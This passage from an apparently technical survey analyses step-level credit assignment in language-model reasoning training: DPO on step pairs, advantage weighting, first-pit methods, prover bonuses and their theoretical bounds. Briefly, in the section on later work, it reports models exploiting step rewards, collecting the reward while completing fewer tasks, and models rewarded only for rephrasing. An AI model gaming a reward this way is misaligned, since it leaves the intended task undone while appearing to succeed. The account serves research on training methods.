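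A model that imitated these solutions did worse than the one that had imitated only GPT-4 and Gemini, and it often produced such steps itself. The researchers then trained the weaker model on pairs of better and worse continuations, built using its own wrong solutions. Its accuracy rose by more than 6 points.

So imitation can spread harmful steps, and training on such pairs can repair at least some of the damage. But this was an easy case. The researchers chose the inserted steps because they usually led to failure, so they had strongly negative advantages. A needless step that seldom does harm would be much harder to detect.

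The false doubling in Betty's problem is a more natural example. In the invented numbers, it lowers the chance of success from 0.85 to 0.55. Suppose the model doubles the price in 10% of its samples and correctly halves it in the other 90%. For the average to be 0.85, the samples that halve it must succeed about 88% of the time, which gives the halving an advantage of about +0.03. Both steps appear in correct solutions, so seeing the difference requires counting how often the model fails after each.

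### Direct preference optimisation

The researchers trained on pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Each training example has a problem, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options, assumes that each response has a reward r and that y⁺ beats y⁻ with probability

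P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for a reward r is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), as in the exponential weighting above. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

Z is the same for both responses to a problem, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the observed preferences then means minimising a loss that contains only the probabilities of the model and the reference policy:

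loss = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)]).

Training needs no separate reward model and no fresh samples. At the start, π equals π_ref, so the difference inside σ is 0 and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69. Each update pushes the probability of y⁺ up and that of y⁻ down, with a weight that shrinks as this difference grows. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model's output could degenerate.

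Setlur and colleagues print the loss without the negative logarithm. Minimising that version would favour the rejected response, so the omission must be a misprint. Their proof relies on the standard result.

### The equivalence theorem

Ordinary DPO compares whole responses. A sound first step in a wrong solution is therefore pushed down along with the error that ruined it, and a spurious step in a correct solution is pushed up. The theorem concerns pairs that differ in a single step. To build one, take a partial solution s from the fine-tuned policy π_sft and sample two possible next steps, a and a′, from the same policy. Then label a as preferred with probability

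σ(A(s, a) − A(s, a′)).

The theorem says that DPO on such pairs, with π_sft as the reference policy, has the same optimum as advantage-weighted regression on steps sampled from π_sft. (The formal statement describes the sampling of the preferred step slightly differently, but the proof uses this version.)

The proof starts from the log-probability of a partial solution plus a next step, which is log π(s) + log π(a | s). Both members of a pair have the same log π(s), so it cancels, and the loss depends only on the two final steps. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the advantage in place of the reward. The optimum therefore multiplies each step's probability under π_sft by exp(A(s, a)/β), up to a normalising constant, as in advantage-weighted regression.

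In Betty's problem, the advantages of halving and doubling differ by about 0.33, so halving is labelled the better step with probability σ(0.33) ≈ 0.58. Even with perfect advantages, 42% of the labels favour doubling, the false step. Training still makes doubling less likely, because the optimum multiplies the odds of halving by exp(0.33/β). At β = 0.3, the researchers' setting for GSM8K, the probability of doubling falls from 10% to about 3.5%. At β = 0.1, their setting for MATH, it falls to 0.4%. Imitating all the correct samples would lower it only to 6.5%.

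The value V(s) cancels within a pair, so Q-values would give the same labels as advantages. The preferred step can come from a wrong solution, and the rejected step can come from a correct one. Wrong answers matter because estimating a step's chance of success requires counting failures as well as successes.

The theorem describes the optimum of an unrestricted policy, one that can set its probabilities separately at every partial solution. It also assumes exact advantages and enough pairs to cover all the choices. A real network uses the same parameters for every partial solution, so changing the probability of one step also changes the probabilities of other steps.

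### The practical algorithm

Most of the experiments used a cheaper procedure from Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Explore*. It relies on finding the "first pit" in a wrong solution, meaning the first step after which the model no longer reaches the right answer. In the version of Setlur and colleagues, the trainer does the following:

1. Sample eight wrong solutions to each problem from the fine-tuned model.
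2. Sample five completions after every step, and score the step 1 if any of them is correct and 0 if all are wrong.
3. Cut each wrong solution off after its first step with a score of 0.
4. Train with DPO on pairs in which a correct solution beats the cut-off one.

The score is a one-sample estimate of the step's value under a "best-of-5" policy, which makes five attempts and keeps a correct one if there is one. If a single completion succeeds with probability Q, best-of-5 succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)⁵. The researchers chose best-of-5 because its estimates are less noisy when most steps have a high value, and because it gives training a stronger policy to improve on. But best-of-5 also hides mistakes that the model can often recover from.

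| Chance that one completion succeeds | Chance that best-of-5 succeeds | Chance that the step scores 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | more than 0.999 | less than 0.1% |
| 0.55 | 0.98 | 2% |
| 0.30 | 0.83 | 17% |
| 0.10 | 0.41 | 59% |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 90% |

Suppose a wrong solution to Betty's problem doubles the price to 200, subtracts 45 and answers 155. The model recovers from the doubling 55% of the time, so that step has only a 2% chance of scoring zero. The pit will almost always be the subtraction, because after writing 200 − 45 = 155 the model will usually report 155.

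What the model learns from this pair depends on the preferred response. In *Self-Explore*, it is a correct completion that starts just before the pit. The model would learn to recover from the doubling, but training would not discourage the doubling itself. In Setlur and colleagues' printed algorithm, the preferred response is a complete correct solution, which may share no steps with the wrong one. Training then makes the doubling less likely, but it does the same to the sound steps before it, unless the correct solution contains them in the same words.

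The full algorithm has a second part that fits Betty's case better. It searches correct solutions for steps with a low estimated value, cuts the solutions off there and uses the shortened versions as rejected responses. On MATH, adding this part lowered the test error at every data size. But the main results come from the first part alone, which does not search correct solutions for bad steps.

The labels also depart from the theorem because a pit always loses its comparison, whereas under the theorem the worse step sometimes wins. When the labels never disagree, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows, so it has no finite optimum. How far the model moves then depends on when training stops as well as on β.

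Hwang and colleagues tested how much the form of the pairs matters, using DeepSeek-Math-7B.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole correct solution | Whole wrong solution | 74.83% | 34.92% |
| Whole correct completion | Pit step only | 78.47% | 37.68% |
| First step of that completion | Pit step only | 75.74% | 35.76% |
| Whole correct completion | Pit step and everything after it | 75.89% | 36.82% |

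The method in the third row is closest to the theorem because its pairs share a partial solution and differ in one step. It beat whole-response pairs by less than a point on each test, and chance could explain the gap on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions. The best version also learns from a whole correct completion, so its gain probably comes partly from ordinary imitation as well as from identifying wrong steps more precisely.

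More thorough checking did not help either. When Hwang and colleagues raised the number of completions per step from 4 to 32 for another model, Mistral-7B, accuracy fell from 70.96% to 70.05% on GSM8K and from 17.48% to 17.10% on MATH. With more completions, a step must have a lower chance of success to count as a pit. The researchers suspect that a step from which the model can occasionally succeed may still be worth avoiding, as advantages would also imply.

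### The eightfold gain

Models trained on these pairs did about as well as models that had imitated GPT-4's and Gemini's solutions to eight times as many problems. This gain in data efficiency was four times the gain from rejection fine-tuning. The chance that at least one of five answers was right also kept rising with more data.

The eightfold figure may sound like a larger gain in accuracy than it is, because imitation improves so slowly. On the fitted trends, eight times as many problems would remove about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The figure also counts only problems, not computation. For wrong solutions of five steps each, the procedure needs 8 × 5 × 5 = 200 extra completions per problem.

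The best evidence that it matters which steps are penalized comes from ordinary DPO. It also used the model's own correct and wrong solutions, but paired whole solutions at random. It did not improve on the fine-tuned model, and it got worse with more training problems. Adjusting β did not fully prevent the decline. Pairing the correct and wrong solutions whose texts differed most helped somewhat, but less than cutting the wrong ones off at the pit. Setlur and colleagues also measured the chance of success after each step. Training on pits raised this chance throughout the solution, while ordinary DPO raised it only at irrelevant steps.

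Whole-response pairs do not always fail, however. In one of Hwang and colleagues' comparisons on GSM8K, Mistral-7B scored 63.68% after rejection fine-tuning, 66.64% after DPO on whole responses and 68.46% after training on pits. They had paired solutions with very different texts, which may partly explain the contrast. They also asked GPT-4 to rate the efficiency of 100 of DeepSeek-Math's solutions, which should penalise needless steps. The average rating rose from 4.07 out of 5 after rejection fine-tuning to 4.35 with whole-response pairs and 4.44 with pits, so most of the improvement did not require locating the bad step.

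### Rewarding progress

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) used step advantages as extra rewards in reinforcement learning with fresh samples, instead of using fixed pairs. The policy's own advantages don't help here, because the policy gradient already contains them on average, and adding them only makes the same update larger.

The researchers therefore took the advantages from a second model, which they called the prover. A step earns a bonus if it raises the prover's chance of finishing the solution correctly. With π as the policy in training and μ as the prover, the effective reward for a step is

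Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a),

where α sets the size of the bonus. In practice, a trained scorer predicts the prover's advantages.

Nearly every step has an advantage of about zero when the prover is so strong that it can finish the solution from almost anywhere, or so weak that it fails from everywhere. The researchers proved that a prover helps most when its advantages vary widely among the steps the policy tends to take, as long as its ranking of those steps doesn't conflict too much with the policy's. In their experiments with Google's Gemma models, the fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both itself and the 9-billion-parameter model.

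Models trained with a strong prover's Q-values as rewards only rephrased the question. Rephrasing does not lower the prover's high chance of success, so it has a high Q-value, but its advantage is about zero because it makes no progress.

With a suitable prover, accuracy was more than 7 points higher than with rewards for final answers only, and training needed about a sixth as many samples, not counting the completions needed to train the scorer. Setlur and colleagues credit most of the gain to exploration: a good step in a failed attempt earns a bonus, so the model tries it again and eventually finds solutions it would otherwise have missed. The experiment supports using step-level credit, but it does not test whether the model drops spurious steps.

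### Later work on step-level credit

Most reinforcement learning on language models still gives every token in a response the same signal, as GRPO does, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) and, for database tasks, *Every Step Counts* (2026) object that filler in a correct solution is then reinforced as much as the decisive step. This is true within a single response but not on average over many fresh samples, so more precise credit does not by itself make harmless filler rarer. To make it rarer, the trainer has to penalize it, and the extra step scores in *Every Step Counts* can act as a penalty.

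Researchers have found several ways to estimate credit within a response. *VinePPO* (2024) estimates the value of each intermediate point by sampling extra completions from it. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes two methods from 2025. TreeRPO samples a branching tree of continuations, and SPO assigns an advantage to each segment of a response. Another survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), covers Process Reward Learning, whose derivation again shows that the best reward for a step is an advantage.

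*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) isolates the effect of assigning credit to individual steps. It scored every reasoning step in the task of writing software tests. Some models received a separate advantage for each step, while others received the same scores merged into one number for the whole response. Separate advantages worked best, raising the share of tests that both exposed a bug and had the correct expected output to 27.69%, from 25.17% with plain GRPO.

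Poor step scores can be worse than none. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) reports a validation score of 32.0 for GRPO alone on tasks in simulated rooms. Adding step credit from a separate decision model raised the score to 71.1, while adding credit from a simple rule that marked down invalid, repeated or ineffective actions lowered it to 11.7. An action can satisfy such a rule without bringing the task closer to completion.

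Models can also learn to exploit step rewards. In the video-editing experiments of *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), training on outcomes alone raised the overall score from 0.284 to 0.413. Adding a step reward with a constant weight lowered scores on three of the four task types, as models collected the step reward and completed fewer tasks. Gradually reducing that weight during training gave the best result, 0.447.

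Assigning credit more finely does not always improve results. *ProCredit* (2026) compared assigning credit to each turn of a multi-turn task with spreading the same credit over the turn's tokens. With per-turn credit, the task completion rate was 8.3 points higher for a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points higher for a 9-billion-parameter one.

*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) derives useful credit for individual tokens from how much more likely each token becomes when the model can see the answer. Unlimited adjustments could destabilise training, so the method prevents them from reversing the sign of the whole response's advantage. Average accuracy on seven mathematics and science benchmarks was 33.97% with token credit and 31.49% without it. The limit means that a bad step in an above-average response can be reinforced less than its neighbours, but the update never directly makes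 it less likely.

On very hard problems, a model's own failures may not reveal which steps matter. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied 334 problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. Completions succeeded 0.0726% of the time when they started just before the first error and 0.0713% when they started just after it. The model was nearly certain to fail either way, so the error's estimated advantage was almost zero.

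Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the model a reference solution and asking it to find its first error and rewrite that one step. Completions from the rewritten step succeeded 1.56% of the time, compared with 0.171% when the model corrected itself without the reference, so most of the useful information came from the reference rather than the failed attempt. They then trained the model to imitate the correction and its own correct steps before the error, and then applied GRPO. The resulting model averaged 34.9% on four hard mathematics benchmarks, compared with 32.0% for GRPO alone and 21.2% for GRPO after imitating the full reference solutions.

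## Whether the theory guarantees better generalisation

Benchmark gains don't show that learning from advantages will generalise better in untested cases. Setlur and colleagues give two theoretical reasons to expect this: an analogy with robust optimisation, and a lower bound on how much advantage weighting improves a fine-tuned model. Neither guarantees that advantage weighting beats further imitation of correct answers. Other researchers have proved gaps between reinforcement learning and imitation, but their proofs depend on what data each method receives.

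### The analogy with robust optimisation

Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss, so a model can fail on a rare kind of example at little cost. Group distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss on the worst group of examples instead:

minimise, over models, the maximum over groups g of (average loss on group g).

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tried this on photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appeared over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A classifier that relies on the background does well on average but fails on those 56. Another task was distinguishing blond from dark hair, where blond men were rare. The method needs a group label for every training example, so someone has to know in advance which correlations are spurious.

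The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

| Training | Birds, ordinary | Birds, robust | Hair colour, ordinary | Hair colour, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until the model fits the training data | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| With a strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so robust training has little left to reduce. When the researchers prevented a perfect fit, robust training beat the best result from ordinary training by 26 percentage points in worst-group accuracy on classifying birds and by 47 on classifying hair colour.

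Setlur and colleagues liken a solution's critical steps, the ones the model must get right to succeed, to these rare groups. Advantage weighting puts extra weight on critical steps that the model often gets wrong, much as robust optimisation puts extra weight on waterbirds on land.

The analogy is exact when the model chooses between two steps and only one leads to a correct answer. If the model takes the right step with probability q, the value of the state is q, so the right step has an advantage of 1 − q and the wrong step has an advantage of −q. The loss on the right step is −log q, so its loss and advantage both rise as q falls. The table shows one round of advantage-weighted regression at β = 0.5.

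| q | Loss on the right step | Advantage | Weight exp(A/β) | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 7.2 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 6.0 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.99 |

The rarest right steps get the most weight, but that weight is capped. The advantages of the two steps always differ by 1, so one round multiplies the odds of the right step by exp(1/β) ≈ 7.4 in every row. A right step that starts at 1% rises only to 7%, with a loss of about 2.7. Robust optimisation would keep raising that step's probability until some other loss was higher. Advantage weighting needs two more rounds, with fresh estimates, to bring it to 80%.

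Outside such forks, a high loss doesn't imply a large advantage. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of opening a solution with "Let us proceed", and the phrase makes no difference to the result. Its loss is 4.61, so an objective that gave more weight to high losses would concentrate on it. Its advantage is zero, so advantage weighting gives it a weight of 1. This is better for removing spurious steps, but it also means that robust optimisation's guarantee of a low loss on every group doesn't carry over to advantage weighting.

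The fork also doesn't show that advantage weighting works better than imitation. Every correct sample takes the right step, so a model that fits its own correct samples takes that step with probability 1. Advantage weighting at q = 0.1 reaches only 0.45. Imitation needs at least one correct sample, but advantage weighting also needs one to estimate that the right step has a positive advantage.

### The lower bound

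The formal result, Theorem B.1 in the appendix of Setlur and colleagues, concerns the model that results from advantage weighting, π_new. Writing J for a policy's success rate and D for the number of synthetic problems, it says that, up to constants,

J(π_new) − J(π_sft) ≥ β E[Σ log Z(s)] − (overestimation of the advantages) − c₀/√D.

Z(s) is the average weight at a state, Σ π_sft(a | s) exp(A(s, a)/β), and the expectation is over solutions that the new model writes. The constant c₀ grows with the variety of policies that training could produce. The printed theorem has a plus sign before c₀/√D, but its proof has a minus sign. The minus must be right, since a plus would make the guarantee strongest with the fewest problems. The overestimation term has a minus sign in the theorem and a plus sign in the proof, and only the minus fits the paper's discussion.

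The proof starts from the fact that a solution's advantages add up to its reward minus the value at the start. Averaging that sum over solutions from a new policy gives the performance-difference lemma:

J(π_new) − J(π_sft) = E[Σ A(s, a)], with solutions from π_new and advantages under π_sft.

Advantage weighting sets π_new = π_sft exp(A/β)/Z, so A = β log(π_new/π_sft) + β log Z. At each state, the first term averaged over the new policy's steps is β times the KL divergence between the two policies. KL divergence is never negative, so the proof drops this term and keeps β log Z as a lower bound on the average advantage.

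Weighting raises the chance of success by 0.161 at the earlier choice between a direct step and a detour, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.3 and β = 0.5. The KL term contributes 0.076 of this gain and β log Z contributes 0.085, so the bound accounts for about half of it.

The bound says that advantage weighting improves on the fine-tuned model it started from. That model had learned only from correct solutions, which is the sense in which the theorem favours wrong answers. It doesn't compare the result with what the same model would gain by imitating its own correct samples. The same lemma covers that case too. Imitating all correct samples changes each step's probability to πQ/V, and the average advantage at a state is then

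Σ π(a | s) (Q/V) (Q − V) = (variance of Q at s)/V.

This gain is never negative, so imitating correct samples also improves on the starting model. For the direct step and the detour, the gain is 0.09/0.6 = 0.15, which is the rise from 0.60 to 0.75 found earlier.

That figure assumes that later steps stay as they were. If the model fits its correct samples perfectly at every step, it reproduces only those solutions, so its success rate on the training problems is 1, which no form of reinforcement learning can exceed. A proof that advantage weighting is better than imitation therefore has to be about limited samples, a network that can't fit them all, or new problems. Theorem B.1 accounts for new problems only through c₀/√D, which assumes that they come from the same distribution as the old ones, so the theorem doesn't cover harder or differently worded problems.

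### Advantages from best-of-five

Theorem B.1 builds on a lemma from *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022). The lemma needs advantages under π_sft. A policy's advantages average to zero under that policy, and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so log Z cannot be negative. But the experiments on mathematics problems estimated success under a best-of-5 policy. Advantages under that policy need not average to zero under π_sft, so this step of the argument no longer holds.

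With best-of-5 the average can be negative. Suppose a model chooses with equal probability between a step that always succeeds and one that always fails. Before the choice, five full attempts succeed with probability 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97. After it, the chance is 1 or 0. The advantages are therefore +0.03 and −0.97, and their average is about −0.47. At β = 1,

log Z = log[0.5 exp(0.03) + 0.5 exp(−0.97)] ≈ −0.35.

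The bound then guarantees only that the success rate will not fall by more than 35 percentage points. The rate actually rises from 0.50 to 0.73, because the good step still gets more weight.

A different argument still supports the claim that the model improves. The best-of-5 success rate, 1 − (1 − Q)⁵, rises whenever Q rises, so it ranks the steps at a state in the same order as Q. Multiplying each step's probability by a weight that increases with Q can't lower the average Q. The average advantage under π_sft is therefore at least zero at every state, so by the lemma the success rate doesn't fall. This argument holds when the estimates are exact, but it no longer gives the size of the gain.

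The gain can be tiny, because best-of-5 advantages barely penalise mistakes that the model can often recover from. In Betty's problem, at β = 0.3, weighting by best-of-5 advantages lowers the probability of doubling the price from 10% to about 9.5%, while weighting by the model's own advantages lowers it to 3.5%.

### When offline reinforcement learning beats imitation

Setlur and colleagues also cite Kumar and colleagues for the claim that reinforcement learning needs less data than imitation. That paper studied offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards. It compared this with behavioural cloning, the robotics term for plain imitation. Let H be the approximate number of steps in a task, |S| the number of possible states and N the number of recorded steps. C measures how poorly the data cover what the best policy does, and C =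 1 means that the best policy produced them. If total reward never exceeds 1, then, up to constants and logarithms, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

- (C − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N with imitation, and
- √(C|S|H/N) + C|S|H/N with a cautious form of offline reinforcement learning.

When the data come from the best policy, the first term in imitation's error bound disappears. Kumar and colleagues proved that no method can then improve on |S|H/N in the worst case, so reinforcement learning has no general advantage when the demonstrations are perfect.

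Reinforcement learning can have a theoretical advantage over imitation when the demonstrations are slightly imperfect and only a few states are critical. A robot crossing a wide room can take many routes, but it has to move precisely at a narrow doorway. A policy trained with rewards can learn that most movements in the open room are good enough, while a cloned policy is trained to match the demonstrator everywhere. If about one state in H is critical, the worst-case shortfall is smaller by a factor of roughly √H for a form of reinforcement learning that stays close to the data. The proof assumes that the data contain every action in every state several times. A language model's data fall far short of that because almost every partial solution is unique.

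The paper reports that when noisy data cover the best policy's actions well enough, the shortfall of reinforcement learning grows only as √H, whereas the shortfall of imitating an expert grows as H. But under the same assumptions, no policy can fall short by more than 1. Since √H is at least 1, the bound excludes no possible shortfall at the coverage level used in the paper, though better coverage can make it informative.

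The closest counterpart to rejection fine-tuning in the paper is filtered cloning, which imitates only the recordings with the highest reward. The researchers prefer reinforcement learning because they expect cloning's error to keep growing with H, but they base this on comparing upper bounds and give no separate theorem. The theorem that Setlur and colleagues adapted compares many rounds of advantage weighting with one round, not with cloning. Many rounds can do better, especially when the data contain good fragments of failed attempts that the policy can join together.

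The experiments favour reinforcement learning more clearly than the theory does. The table shows success rates on three simulated robot-grasping tasks with equal amounts of data. The reinforcement learning method was conservative Q-learning, which keeps its value estimates low by design.

| Method and data | Pick, place, open and grasp | Close, open and grasp | Open and grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, expert data | 14.5% | 17.4% | 33.2% |
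| Reinforcement learning, expert data, untuned | 12.3% | 20.0% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, expert data, tuned | 23.5% | 49.7% | 51.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, noisy data | 85.7% | 90.3% | 92.4% |

Failed attempts were very useful here, which supports the idea of learning from mistakes. On expert data, most of the benefit depended on tuning.

### Does imitation get worse on long tasks?

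The older argument against imitation is that errors compound. One mistake leads the policy into an unfamiliar state, where it makes more mistakes, so the total error can grow with the square of the task's length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this need not happen when the policy is trained with the logarithmic loss, the loss used to train language models.

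Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Until their first disagreement, the expert and the imitator visit the same states. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whether one follows the expert's run or the imitator's. A disagreement costs at most R, the largest possible total reward, however many mistakes follow it. With n complete demonstrations and a finite set Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's, the expected loss of reward is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

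8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

The number of steps doesn't appear in the bound. With a reward of 0 or 1, a million candidate policies and 10,000 demonstrations, the imitator's success rate is at most 1.4 percentage points below the expert's, with 95% confidence.

Foster and colleagues compared imitation from recordings with online imitation, in which the learner can ask the expert for advice during its own attempts. They were not replying directly to Kumar and colleagues, and the two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Kumar and colleagues counted recorded steps (N) and Foster and colleagues counted whole demonstrations (n). A demonstration has about H steps, so H/N is roughly 1/n, and the shortfall |S|H/N for perfect data becomes roughly |S|/n. Neither bound gets worse with length when data is counted in demonstrations.

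An expert that chooses among several actions at random is harder to imitate. The error can then shrink as slowly as 1/√n, with a coefficient that depends on how much the expert's advantages vary. The variance of the total reward limits this coefficient. The model's own correct solutions all have a reward of 1, so this variance is zero and the 1/√n term disappears. The theory still assumes that the network can represent a policy that makes all the right choices, which can fail if each right choice takes a calculation that the network hasn't learned. In experiments with small transformers that had to close brackets in the right order, the imitator got worse as sequences grew longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task needing a more complex policy at greater lengths.

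They also constructed two-step problems in which advantages help a great deal. The expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern that takes many demonstrations to copy. A learner that receives the expert's advantages for the states it visits itself can ignore the pattern and choose good actions after a few attempts. Adding advantages to the expert's recordings doesn't help. The pattern is like a feature of style that doesn't affect reward but that imitation still has to copy. The proof shows that such problems exist, though the researchers call their example somewhat contrived.

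### Learning to backtrack

Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, proved a much larger gap for a model that searches a maze. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as an automatic answer check.) W branches lead from a fork to W dead-end nodes, one of which is the target. Each branch is a chain of K sections, and each section has L parallel edges connecting the same two points. The model chooses its next edge based only on its current edge and direction, not the target's name, so it can only search until it reaches the target by chance.

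Before further training, the model chooses evenly among the available edges. Supervised fine-tuning uses only shortest paths to the targets, which teach the model to keep going forward. Because these paths never go backward, they don't change what the model does after a dead end. On the way back, it repeatedly reaches a point with one exit towards the fork and L exits that lead forward again. If it takes one of the L, it keeps going forward, as it was trained to, until it returns to the dead end. To get out, it has to choose the exit towards the fork by chance in all K sections, so the expected search time grows as W × Lᴷ.

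Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own walks, including the failed ones. The model learns to keep moving in its current direction, whether forward or backward, and its search time grows only as W × K. In a simulation with W = K = 15 and L = 5, the trained model needed about 900 steps on average. The imitator's search time includes a factor of 5¹⁵, which is about 30 billion.

The reward in this proof subtracts a penalty for the length of the walk. Without this penalty or a time limit, every walk would eventually reach the target and earn the full reward, so all advantages would be zero. The researchers also assumed perfect pretraining and a simplified update that uses only the sign of each gradient. Barring the imitator from using the same edge twice in the same direction cuts its search time to the order of W × K × L, so even a simple external search program that enforces this rule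 removes most of the gap.

Wei and Kim then showed that supervised fine-tuning on walks from the model trained with reinforcement learning closes the gap completely. The imitator had done worse because its demonstrations contained no retreats. The theorem doesn't cover rejection fine-tuning, which would train on the original model's successful walks. Those walks would contain retreats, and a time limit would favour the more efficient ones.

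### When the advantages are wrong

All the positive results for advantage weighting need good advantage estimates. Setlur and colleagues warn that needless steps can become entrenched. This entrenchment reinforces itself, because training makes an overrated step more common, and later samples then make it look even better.

With exact advantages, this spiral would tend to slow down. If the model takes a step with probability p, the step's advantage is 1 − p times the difference between the success rates with and without it, so the advantage shrinks to zero as p approaches 1. But the difference can grow if the model loses the ability to finish without the step. Suppose a model doubles the price in 90% of its solutions to problems like Betty's, and succeeds 80% of the time after doubling but only 60% of the time otherwise, because it has had little practice at the direct route. Doubling then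 has a true advantage of +0.02, and training on that advantage would give the model even less practice at the direct route. Sampling more completions to improve the estimate wouldn't help, because +0.02 is the correct value for a policy with this habit. Using advantages from another model without the habit might help.

Random errors matter too, since one lucky success in five completions raises the estimated Q-value by 0.2. Best-of-5 reduces this noise for steps with high success rates, but it reduces the differences between those steps even more. If we average five completions after halving and five after doubling, the true gap of 0.33 is about 1.2 times the standard error of the difference. If we instead use each set of five for a single best-of-5 result, the gap shrinks to 0.02, about 0.14 times the standard error. For steps that rarely succeed, the two methods are about equally informative.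 Setlur and colleagues also warn that with many more than five attempts, one success among many failures is enough to make a bad step look good.

### The star-graph experiment

To study these effects where the critical step was known, Setlur and colleagues used a task from Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan's *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. The model receives a shuffled list of connections between numbered nodes, which form two paths out of a central node. It has to write the path from the centre to a given end. In one example, the paths are 8–3–10–1 and 8–17–14–13, and the end is 13, so the answer is 8, 17, 14, 13.

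Only the choice between 3 and 17 is difficult, and the general way to make it is to trace the path backward from 13. After that choice, the model can find each next node by looking up the previous one in the list. The model quickly learns this lookup by imitation, which leaves one hard token per problem. It can reduce its loss on that token by memorising the answer for each training graph, but then it has to guess on new graphs and is right about half the time.

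The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model with 125 million parameters, on 30,000 graphs. They saved it at three points and continued training from each on pairs of steps. These pairs followed the equivalence theorem more closely than those in the mathematics experiments, because both steps came after the same partial path and the step with the highest estimated advantage was preferred to the one with the lowest. The model generated new samples after every update.

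| Starting point | State of the model | Effect of training on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration 60 | Under-trained, high loss on training and new graphs | Training loss and test error fell sharply |
| Iteration 200 | Lowest loss on held-out graphs | Training loss and test error fell sharply |
| Iteration 580 | Over-trained, low loss on training graphs only | No improvement over continued imitation |

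The first node is a fork as described above, since only one choice can lead to the right end. A model that guesses has q = 0.5, which gives the right node an advantage of 0.5. Once the model has memorised the training graphs and picks the right node 99% of the time, the advantage is 0.01 and there are hardly any failures to learn from. Sagawa and colleagues' classifiers had the same problem when they fitted every training image.

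Memorising the first node is a shortcut that earns the full reward on training graphs but is useless on others. Training on pairs helped while the shortcut was still incomplete, but could not remove it once it was complete. The choice of problems probably matters as much as the learning rule here. On graphs outside the fine-tuning set, the over-trained model would still have guessed wrongly about half the time, and those failures would have given the right node a large advantage again.

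Unlike in the mathematics experiments, differences in style or in the variety of correct answers can't explain the gain here, because each graph has only one correct path and the model's own correct answers are identical to the demonstrations. But training on pairs also concentrates the update on the first node, the one hard token, while imitation spreads its loss over the whole path. Imitation with extra weight on the first node would show how much of the gain depends on training on wrong answers.

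## The view that penalising wrong answers preserves other solutions

Penalising a wrong answer rules out only that answer directly, while training a model to copy one correct solution may make it less likely to produce the others. If this difference holds in training, wrong answers are useful even when nobody knows which step went wrong.

Researchers test this view with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 also counts problems the model solves only rarely. If a model comes to use only one approach to each problem, pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls.

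### What one update does to the alternatives

At each point in a response, the network gives every possible next token v a score z_v, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π_v = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u), summed over all tokens u.

Suppose the model samples token y. The gradient of log π_y is 1 − π_y with respect to the logit of y and −π_v with respect to the logit of any other token v. An update of size η changes the logits as follows.

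| Update | Logit of the sampled token y | Logit of any other token v |
|---|---|---|
| Reward y | rises by η(1 − π_y) | falls by ηπ_v |
| Penalise y | falls by η(1 − π_y) | rises by ηπ_v |

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) base their case for penalising wrong answers on what happens to the tokens the model didn't sample. Penalising the sampled token raises the logits of these alternatives in proportion to the probabilities the model already gave them, whereas rewarding it lowers their logits, even for tokens that would also have led to a correct answer.

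In this example, a weak model is choosing the next word in its solution to Betty's problem. "Halve" and "Add" lead to correct solutions, and "Double" and "Triple" lead to wrong ones. The table shows each word's probability after one update with η = 1.

| Update | Double (wrong) | Halve (correct) | Add (correct) | Triple (wrong) |
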